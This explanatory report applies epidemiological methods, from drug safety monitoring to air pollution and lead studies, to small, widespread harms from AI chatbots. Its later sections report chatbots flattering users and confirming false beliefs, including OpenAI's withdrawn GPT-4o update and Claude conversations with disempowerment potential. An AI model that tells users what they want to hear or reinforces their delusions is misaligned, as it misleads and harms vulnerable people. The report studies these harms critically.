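| Evaluation after approval | Safety studies in larger and more varied groups of patients | Tests at other hospitals, at later dates and on difficult cases, and studies of how staff use the system |
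| Case reports | Reports that include the dose, batch and other medicines | Reports that include the model version, other software and the events before the error |
| Shared standards | Common terms for reactions and a common format for records | Common terms for data, models and how people tested them |
| Judging the cause | Stopping and restarting the drug | Reproducing the error and removing parts of the system one at a time |
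| Telling people | Leaflets that list reactions by frequency and seriousness | Similar documents for doctors and patients, and a public database |

Judging the cause may be easier for software than for drugs. An engineer can often run the same scan through a model repeatedly, then change one setting and run it again, without putting a patient at risk. But this shows only why the model gave a wrong answer, not how that answer affected the patient. Most of the proposals also start with an error that someone has noticed, so they would do little to reveal a small increase in a common illness.

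A sepsis model made by Epic, an American medical records company, shows why researchers need outcomes as well as error reports. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to predict which patients would develop this dangerous reaction to infection. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes how outside researchers checked its predictions against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model gave an alert in only a third of those. Only 12% of all its alerts were correct. A doctor who treated one of the missed patients would have had no particular reason to blame software that had given no alert. But the study doesn't show that the model harmed anyone, because doctors may have recognised the sepsis themselves.

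Hospitals have begun to build systems for this kind of monitoring. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) mentions two. VAMOS monitors the AI tools in use at Vanderbilt University's medical centre, and MedLog is a protocol for logging each use of AI in patient care. Such a log could show which patients were exposed to an AI tool and when, as prescription records do for drugs.

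Kellogg and colleagues suggest pooling errors from every task that depends on the same ability. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, write up appointments and draft instructions for patients. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the errors from all three tasks, it discovers that the model omits information when its input is too long. Pooling would help with rare errors spread across many departments, but it still depends on someone noticing the individual errors.

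### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A rofecoxib tablet in 2004 was the same as one in 2000, so researchers could combine five years of data. AI companies change their models often, and Kellogg and colleagues point out that a hospital may not know when a supplier has done so. Suppose a harmful version of a chatbot is in use for a tenth of the year and doubles the risk of an illness during that time. Averaged over the whole year, the relative risk would be only 1.1. With a baseline rate of 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 people per group to detect the doubling, but about 163,000 to detect the averaged increase.

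Frequent changes to a model can also help researchers who know the dates. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it carried out a kind of dechallenge on all its users at once. Anyone with daily data on users' moods could have checked whether they got worse during the release and better afterwards, though this would reveal only quick effects.

A chatbot also has no fixed dose. In the Californian study, the higher risk at higher doses of rofecoxib was part of the evidence against the drug, although Moslemzadeh and colleagues found similar risks at both doses. For a chatbot, researchers could count messages or hours, but one conversation about suicide may matter more than a hundred about recipes. Heavy use may also result from illness. Drug researchers know this problem well, because people sometimes take a medicine for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease, and the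 medicine then appears to have caused it.

Most people use chatbots without a prescription, so their medical records don't show the exposure. The records also omit medicines bought without a prescription. Moslemzadeh and colleagues, for example, knew who had received rofecoxib and when, but had no record of the aspirin that patients bought for themselves. A researcher using the same British records to study a chatbot would see the heart attacks or depression but not who had used the chatbot.

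The company that makes the chatbot has the missing data on use, often down to the second, but it usually doesn't know which users later became ill. For rofecoxib, outsiders could get data on both use and illness without Merck's help. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills describes how researchers at Vanderbilt used records from Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covering more than 375,000 people, to test Merck's claim that naproxen protected the heart. They found no sign that it did. A hospital can run a similar check on an AI system it uses if it logs each use, because it also has the patients' records. For a consumer chatbot, outsiders would have to ask users how they use it or persuade the company to share its data.

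## What has environmental epidemiology learned about small risks to many people?

Air pollution researchers have no prescription records to show who was exposed. Most people never learn how much pollution they breathe, and death certificates usually list a cause such as heart disease or pneumonia. Epidemiologists still found the harm by comparing death counts for whole populations across places and years.

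### The London smog

In December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London for five days. According to National Geographic, the government took it for an ordinary smog and responded slowly, while florists ran out of flowers and undertakers ran out of coffins. A family doctor might have seen two or three extra patients die of bronchitis or heart failure, which could happen in any bad winter. Only London's death statistics showed the scale of the disaster, which early reports put at 3,000 to 4,000 deaths.

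The official estimates stopped at 20 December, but the death rate stayed about 50% above the previous year's in January and 40% above it in February. The government blamed influenza. Fifty years later, epidemiologists tested that explanation. London had 8,275 more deaths between 21 December and the end of February than in the same period a year earlier. At one London medical practice, about 6% of patients caught influenza that winter, and the practice's records over two decades suggested that it killed about 0.2% of those who caught it. In a population of 8.6 million, that gives:

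Influenza deaths ≈ 8,600,000 × 0.06 × 0.002 ≈ 1,030

Assuming other infection rates raised the estimate of influenza deaths to about 1,400. To explain all the extra deaths, influenza would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice the proportion of those infected. If pollution caused the rest, it killed about 12,000 people that winter.

The higher figure is less certain. Few things other than the smog could have caused a jump in deaths within days, but a slow excess over ten weeks has more possible causes, and a single earlier winter is a weak baseline for comparison. Pollution also stayed above normal through January, so the five days of smog may not have caused all the later deaths.

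The disaster helped bring about Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956. But Dialogue Earth's *The truth about London's killer fog* points out that everyday pollution killed thousands more people each year than crises like the smog, and that hardly anyone noticed at the time.

### Six cities

To measure the effect of everyday pollution, researchers had to compare people who breathed different air for years. Between 1974 and 1977, a Harvard team randomly selected adults in six American communities, including Steubenville, an industrial city in Ohio, and a group of small towns around Portage, Wisconsin. The team asked about smoking, education and health, measured the pollution in each community, and recorded who died.

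Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the main results in 1993, in *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*. They had followed 8,111 people for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted. *Particulate Matter Air Pollution*, a later review, gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.08 to 1.47. Deaths rose most clearly with fine particles (PM2.5), which are less than a thirtieth as wide as a human hair.

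The study strongly influenced the US limits on fine particles introduced in 1997, and opponents of the limits attacked it. *The EPAs Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards Lung Disease and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010) calls a relative risk of 1.26 weak and argues that the rules cost at least $70 billion a year without improving public health.

It's true that a small relative risk is easier to explain away. Suppose smoking doubles the death rate and 35% of people in the cleanest city smoke. Smoking alone could produce a relative risk of 1.26 if 70% of people in the dirtiest city smoked:

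(1 + 0.70) ÷ (1 + 0.35) ≈ 1.26

Researchers who had asked everyone about smoking would not miss a difference that large. But to produce a relative risk of 1.05, like the invented chatbot's, only 42% of people in the dirtiest city would have to smoke. An overlooked habit just seven percentage points more common among chatbot users could create the whole apparent effect.

The study also had only six communities, with one central pollution monitor in each, so any other difference between the communities could have misled the researchers. Larger studies reduced this problem. *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study* used American Cancer Society data on about 550,000 adults across the United States and found a relative risk of 1.17 between the most and least polluted areas.

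Critics in Congress also attacked the Harvard team's work as "secret science" because the team kept participants' health records confidential, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), industry and campaign groups all called for an independent check, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2005) explain in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I*. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle makers fund jointly, organised one. Its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) covered both the Harvard and the Cancer Society data. Without the participants' records being published, outside researchers audited a sample of them, recalculated the results and then tried different statistical models. They still found the link between pollution and deaths. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative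 Risk Assessment* adds that differences in income, education, poverty and unemployment between areas did not explain the Cancer Society result.

*Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, Laden and colleagues, 2012) extended the Harvard study to 2009, by which time 4,495 of its 8,096 participants had died. Each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air was associated with a 14% higher death rate (confidence interval 7% to 22%). The researchers found a straight-line relationship down to 8 micrograms, about half the American limit at the time, although critics had suggested that the harm might disappear at low concentrations. Among people who had never smoked, the increase was 9%, but the interval included zero.

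Other studies give different estimates of the size of the effect. *Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality* lists a 6% increase per 10 micrograms from a later analysis of the Cancer Society data, less than half the Harvard figure. *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease* found essentially no link with overall deaths in a group of male health professionals. The evidence that fine particles shorten lives is strong because many other studies have found the same thing, but no single study establishes the size of the effect.

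### Lead and the children near a threshold

Air pollution studies count deaths, but a slight loss of ability is also a harm. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in baby teeth from schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with the most lead scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test than those with the least. A parent or teacher could not notice a gap that small in one child.

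A small shift in an average can have a large effect at the extremes. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a score below 70 is one of the usual signs of intellectual disability. If every child in a population lost five points, the proportions would change as follows:

| | Average of 100 | Average of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Children scoring below 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
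| Children scoring above 130 | 2.3% | 1.0% |

Among a million children, about 25,000 more would score below 70. Even a one-point loss would add about 3,800.

Children with more lead in their bodies often come from poorer families, so critics argued that poverty or the parents' own abilities explained the gap. Two psychologists also accused Needleman of manipulating the analysis, but investigators found errors and no misconduct. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues produced better evidence by combining seven studies that had followed 1,333 children and adjusting for the mother's IQ and the quality of the home. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with an estimated loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of 1.9 points. Lead therefore seemed to do more damage per microgram at low levels, which regulators had once considered safe.

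The evidence on lead complicates the earlier example of a chatbot update that makes a million people slightly more anxious, which assumed that nobody ended up badly off. If some users were already close to a clinical anxiety disorder, a small increase in anxiety could take them over the threshold.

The number of children who cross a threshold is still a poor measure of total harm. A child whose IQ falls from 71 to 69 may lose no more than one whose IQ falls from 101 to 99, although the first may now qualify for a diagnosis. A full account would count the five points that each of the million children lost.

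### Asbestos and decades of delay

Lead's effects on children appear within a few years, but asbestos can take most of a working life to cause cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll studied 113 men who had worked with asbestos in a British textile factory for at least 20 years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure.

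Britain recorded about 150 deaths from mesothelioma in 1968 and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, although it had used most of its asbestos before 1980 and banned the last type in 1999. Someone who judged asbestos by its first four years of use would have seen almost none of these deaths. Once enough cases had appeared, researchers could forecast later ones by tracking men born in the same years, but not very precisely. In 1995 Julian Peto and colleagues predicted that deaths among British men would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year around 2020, but the actual peak was a little over 2,000.

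Like the rare cancer that DES caused, mesothelioma is easy to trace to its cause, asbestos. British officials estimate that asbestos kills about as many people through lung cancer as through mesothelioma, but smoking causes so many lung cancers that they can count the asbestos cases only statistically.

Air pollution may also have effects that last for decades. *Historic air pollution exposure and long-term mortality risks in England and Wales* found that people who lived in smokier areas in 1971 were still slightly more likely to die between 2002 and 2009. The odds were 2% higher for each 10 micrograms of smoke, compared with 5% in the first decade after 1971. The researchers adjusted for social class and region, but areas that were smoky in 1971 may also have had dirtier air later.

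The delay between exposure and harm is hard to measure when exposure is steady. Lepeule and colleagues found that deaths were most closely associated with pollution in the previous year, but a city with dirty air one year usually had dirty air the next, so they couldn't separate the effects of pollution in each of the past five years. Researchers would have the same trouble measuring delayed harm in someone who used a chatbot every day.

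### What are "attributable deaths"?

To find how much of a disease an exposure causes in a whole population, epidemiologists need to include the people who were not exposed. Suppose a population has N people and a share p of them are exposed. The baseline rate is B and the relative risk is RR. The unexposed people have N × (1 − p) × B cases, and the exposed people have N × p × B × RR. Together these make:

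Total cases = N × B × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Without the exposure there would be N × B cases, so the extra cases number N × B × p(RR − 1). Dividing the extra cases by the total gives the population attributable fraction:

Population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If half the population is exposed and the relative risk is 1.05, the fraction of cases attributable to the exposure is 0.025 ÷ 1.025, or 2.4%. If the invented chatbot's 100 million users lived in a country of 200 million people, 10,000 of the country's 410,000 annual cases of the disorder would be extra. An exposure that tripled the risk for 1% of the population would account for only 2.0% of cases.

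The formula is valid only if the exposure causes the difference in rates. It can also give the wrong answer if researchers use a relative risk (RR) adjusted for other factors, because exposed people may have had a different baseline rate. A safer version multiplies the share of cases who were exposed by (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

Pollution has many levels, so researchers apply the same idea to each one. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) combines each country's population, exposure to pollution and existing disease rates with curves that relate exposure to the risk of each disease. The exposure estimates come from satellites, ground monitors and atmospheric models, and cover the world in squares about 11 kilometres wide.

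Air pollution caused an estimated 7.9 million deaths in 2023, with an uncertainty range of 6.4 to 9.4 million, or about one death in eight worldwide. Outdoor fine particles account for 4.9 million, smoke from household fuels for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000. These add up to more than 7.9 million because the categories overlap. For example, smoke from a cooking stove also pollutes the air outside.

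WHO's *Health effects of air pollution* gives a lower total of about 6.6 million deaths a year. The totals depend partly on which diseases researchers include. Dementia accounts for 626,000 of the 7.9 million deaths in the Health Effects Institute's latest report, the first in which the institute counted it. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* reported results from a newer model, which estimates that 136 low- and middle-income countries could avoid 9.43 million deaths a year by meeting the WHO guideline for fine particles. That is almost twice the Health Effects Institute's worldwide estimate for outdoor particles. Researchers estimated these deaths rather than counting them individually, so the gap must come from the models and their data.

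"Attributable deaths" are the difference between the deaths in a given year and the deaths researchers would expect if exposure had been much lower. These deaths came early, but the total does not show how early or for whom. In 2010 a British government advisory committee, COMEAP, estimated that fine particles from human activity had an effect equivalent to 29,000 deaths in the UK in 2008, with a loss of 340,000 years of life. The death rates would fit pollution acting alone on 29,000 people, who would have lost almost 12 years each. They would also fit the explanation the committee thought more likely, that pollution had contributed to perhaps 200,000 deaths and shortened those lives by about two years on average.

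This is why nobody can list the 29,000 deaths. A list would require separating the people whom pollution killed from those it did not affect, but pollution may have contributed to most of the 200,000 deaths along with smoking, age and heart disease. An investigator can sometimes show that it contributed to a particular death. In 2020 a London coroner ruled that air pollution had contributed to the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma who lived near a busy road. But counting such rulings, even thousands of them, would not give the attributable total, because a contributing cause may shorten a life by a day or by decades.

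### Many people at small risk

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in 1985 why many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but women under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall.

Safeguards that protect only vulnerable users could therefore miss most of a harm. Suppose one million of the invented chatbot's users are vulnerable, and the chatbot gives each of them an extra 1-in-500 chance of the disorder, adding 2,000 cases a year. The other 99 million users have an extra risk of only about 1 in 12,000, but they account for the remaining 8,000 cases. Perfectly protecting every vulnerable user would prevent 2,000 cases, while changing the chatbot to cut everyone's extra risk by 30% would prevent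 3,000.

The broader change might be harder to defend to users. A measure that does a lot of good for a population may offer very little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Almost all of the 99 million would have stayed well anyway, and they might reasonably dislike the chatbot becoming less useful.

Rose's argument doesn't show that broad measures are always better. If the heaviest 1% of users bore the entire risk, as in an earlier example, protecting them would prevent all 10,000 cases without changing the chatbot for anyone else. Vulnerable users may also deserve special protection because each faces a greater danger. A company can't know how much a targeted safeguard will achieve until it measures how the risk is distributed.

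### Treating AI as an exposure

In April 2026, Parikh and colleagues proposed studying AI much as researchers study air pollution. They borrowed from pollution research the distinction between ambient exposure, which is the pollution in the shared air, and personal exposure, which is what one person breathes in. A government might address ambient exposure to AI by regulating the algorithms that institutions use, and researchers could study it by comparing places with different rules. Education could address personal exposure by changing how people use chatbots, and researchers could study it by following individual users over time. AI differs from air pollution in that a single update can change the exposure of millions of people at once, wherever they live.

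Epidemiologists also need to decide what part AI plays in the relationship they are studying. Parikh and colleagues describe four possible roles:

| Role | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Affects health itself | A teenager's daily use of a companion chatbot changes the risk of depression |
| Confounder | Affects both the supposed cause and the outcome | A feed algorithm keeps teenagers online for longer and also shows them upsetting posts, so a study blames the hours online |
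| Mediator | Carries the effect of something else | Richer people can pay for better AI tools, which give them better health information |
| Effect modifier | Makes another effect stronger or weaker | An AI system helps inexperienced doctors make fewer mistakes |

The researchers say that the last two roles are mostly conjecture so far.

Standard methods assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption can fail for AI because recommendation algorithms learn from everyone's behaviour, so what one person does with AI can change what their friends see. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be anxious without AI. If AI raised this to 12% among users and 11% among their friends who don't use it, a study comparing the two groups would find a relative risk of 1.09, when the true figure for users is 1.2. Researchers could instead compare whole schools or towns, as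 the Harvard team compared cities, but they would need a lot of them.

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of chatbots and depression in 13- to 17-year-olds. It would recruit teenagers who had never been diagnosed with depression and measure their chatbot use for 12 months, using app logs as well as questionnaires because people misjudge their own screen time. The outcome would be a new episode of depression, defined as a doctor's diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships.

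This design would still leave difficult problems. Early depression might lead teenagers to a chatbot, just as early symptoms lead patients to a medicine. The effect of time with a chatbot also depends on what it replaces, such as sleep or a worse website. The study would also have to be large. If 5% of teenagers normally became depressed in a year, the sample-size formula used in drug trials gives about 5,300 people per group to detect a 25% relative increase and about 122,000 to detect a 5% relative increase.

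The share of people exposed is easier to find. In a US survey of 1,163 adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. If that use raised the risk of some disorder by 5%, it would account for 2.8% of cases among adults. But the 5% is invented, and the true effect could just as well be zero or a reduction in risk.

Parikh and colleagues stress that their comparison with pollution could make AI seem more harmful than it is. AI can improve people's health, and more use may not mean more harm. For example, moderate use might help people while heavy use harms them. Suppose 5% of people who don't use a chatbot become depressed, compared with 4% of moderate users and 7% of heavy users. If two-thirds of users are moderate users, the average among all users is also 5%, so a study that only compared users with non-users would find no effect.

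The exposure also keeps changing as companies update their models. Chatbots adapt to each user too, so two teenagers who report using the same product for an hour a day may have had very different conversations.

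## What do chatbot usage logs show about diffuse harm?

The company that runs a chatbot stores what users type, so it can see how two teenagers' conversations differ. It can also search millions of conversations for signs of harm with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, without waiting for anyone to complain or talk to a journalist. Because the company knows how many people use the chatbot, it can calculate how common those signs are among users. OpenAI has used AI models to review conversations for misbehaviour, and they found some problems that users seemed to have missed.

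A company still has to decide what to search for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators once looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### OpenAI's estimates

By October 2025 the company was looking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress:

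| | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% show explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%, including implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts |
| Attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% show potentially heightened levels | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

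To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and looked for the signs in real conversations. The guide to attachment, for example, distinguishes ordinary enjoyment from an exclusive bond that harms someone's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. OpenAI calls the results initial and warns that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods will change.

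The estimates count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. A user who describes a suicide plan is part of the 0.15% even if the chatbot persuades them to call a helpline. OpenAI also reported that its latest update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its rules on suicide and self-harm by about 65%. But it gave only the relative change, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The new model passed 91% of the company's test conversations on the subject, but OpenAI had chosen difficult ones, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to the 1.2 million real users. Estimating how many real conversations went badly requires a failure rate for ordinary use.

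Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. This agreement is modest, since people choosing between two options at random could agree half the time. It also concerns the quality of ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identified the users who were ill.

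OpenAI's newer figures mostly describe the chatbot's behaviour or how long people use it. OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. Its first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, found that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A low average is weak evidence of safety if most of the harm falls on the heaviest users.

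凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, adds that nearly half of teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but some of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. Finding out how many would require a comparison with teenagers who saw no reminder.

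None of these figures updates the 2025 estimates of distress. Google, Meta and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, do not appear to have published comparable estimates.

### Why rare conditions are hard to count

Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier correctly flags 99% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be:

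| | Signs of psychosis or mania | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 693 | 9,993 | 10,686 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 989,307 | 989,314 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.07% of users, about 15 times the true share, and only 6.5% of the people it flags have the signs. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 800 million users, this classifier would flag about 8.5 million people a week, far too many for staff to check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that could not keep up with reviewing disturbing messages.

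Epidemiologists have a standard way to correct for a test's errors:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.010686 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.99 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.07%, which is the right answer. But the correction works only if researchers know the specificity almost exactly. If the classifier flags 1.07% of users, a tiny change in the assumed specificity has a large effect:

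| Assumed specificity | Corrected share of users |
|---|---|
| 98.90% | −0.03%, which is impossible |
| 98.95% | 0.02% |
| 99.00% | 0.07% |
| 99.05% | 0.12% |
| 99.10% | 0.17% |

An error in the classifier's sensitivity matters much less than an error in its specificity. If the sensitivity were only 80%, the corrected share would be 0.09%. To measure the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, researchers would have to test the classifier on about 150,000 people known to have no signs. Even then, the corrected share could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%.

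Checking a random sample of the people the classifier flags is more efficient. If clinicians examined 1,000 of them and found 65 real cases, they could multiply that 6.5% by the 1.07% of people flagged and get 0.07%, with a margin of error from about 0.05% to 0.09%. This estimate omits the cases the classifier missed. In the example there are seven among 989,314 unflagged people, so a clinician would have to review about 140,000 of them to expect to find one. Clinicians might also disagree about who is ill, since they could read the chats but couldn't interview anyone.

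A classifier with 99% specificity would flag 1% of users even if all of them were well, so OpenAI's 0.07% can't be the raw output of one. Either OpenAI's method raises far fewer false alarms or the company corrected for them. OpenAI's report gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far 0.07% might be from the true figure.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed public study of chatbot logs, examines how often a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, call this disempowerment, a subtler harm than psychosis. They analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025.

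A single conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that it could happen. They distinguished three kinds. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each:

| Potential for | Example | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is watching them | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
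| Value judgement distortion | A user relies on Claude to decide whether a partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Action distortion | A user sends romantic messages that Claude wrote word for word | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

The examples show the type of behaviour, and its severity depends on how far it goes. Potential action distortion is mild when someone asks once whether to send a message now or later, and severe when someone asks Claude what to do about work, relationships and meals and can't decide without it. It was the rarest type at the severe level but the most common at the mild level.

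The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, or about 270, the user had acted on Claude's advice or wording in a way that didn't reflect their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That seems likely, but the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples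 for testing the classifiers that detect actual harm, and false positives would make the figures too high.

### How accurate were the Claude ratings?

AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233. In a sample of 50 conversations, Opus's ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a separate test, Haiku wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

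A test on 50 conversations is too small to confirm rates this low. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion, or 1% of the 110,233 it read. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of harmless conversations, false alarms could account for nearly all of those severe ratings. Even a perfect score on 50 harmless conversations would leave a false alarm rate as high as 6% possible, by the rule of three from drug trials. The true rate is probably lower, because most of Opus's errors were by a single level, so many conversations it wrongly rated severe would still have been moderate.

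For example, one classifier was meant to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also mistakenly flagged users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture of how people use Claude and shouldn't be treated as a precise measurement.

### Users, messages and conversations

OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users during a week, while Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion, meaning that Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations. The two rates measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence.

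Converting between a rate per conversation and a rate per user requires knowing how severe conversations are spread among users. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week and 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe. If every severe conversation involves a different person, 0.77% of users have one each week. If the same few people have all the severe conversations and no other kind, the figure is 0.077%. The first pattern would be a diffuse risk, and the second would be a serious problem for a small group whom a company might be able to help directly. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

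Weekly figures are also hard to convert into yearly ones. The yearly figure is 0.15% of users if the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, but 7.8% if they are different people each week.

A rate per message or conversation depends on how much people use the chatbot for other things. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the rate of disempowerment potential per conversation would fall, though just as many people would have troubling conversations. For the same reason, a rate from Claude may not apply to a chatbot that people use mainly for companionship. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but they expect the true rates to differ between companies.

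### Is disempowerment becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released shortly before the increase, may have been more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. However, the increase built up over several months, and Anthropic says that flattery has been declining from one generation of its models to the next. Users were also discussing more personal subjects, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

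The share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering may have risen because people became more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or because a different group of users started giving ratings. Better models alone could also produce the trend. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a new model prevents 300 of the complaints, 700 rated conversations remain and 50 of them are potentially disempowering, so the rate rises from 5% to about 7% with no increase in harm. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

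### Why satisfied users may not be safe

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of all three kinds. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations highly, because they thought Claude had helped them discover the truth.

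A company that treats satisfaction as a measure of safety could therefore mistake a harmful change for an improvement, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. A conversation's tone can mislead in the same way, because someone might sound more positive after Claude confirms their suspicions. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that people usually became more positive while talking to Claude about personal matters, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns.

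Training can carry the problem into later models. Developers often decide which answers to reward in training by using a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it means the preference model did little to reduce such answers.

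A more favourable explanation for the ratings is that some people want a clear answer or a ready-made message, and may be better off with one. A user who struggles to write a difficult letter to a relative might get a better result from Claude and be right to approve. The researchers accept that their result may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. They also didn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users may therefore be highly satisfied whether the chatbot harmed or helped them, and a company needs other evidence to tell which happened.

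### What happens outside the conversation

Logs rarely show whether a chatbot caused someone's distress. About 1 in 300 Claude conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis, and potential disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users. Claude might have worsened some of these users' distress, or the distress might have led them to Claude. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, users sought confirmation of their beliefs and then built on it, though some probably held those beliefs before they opened Claude.

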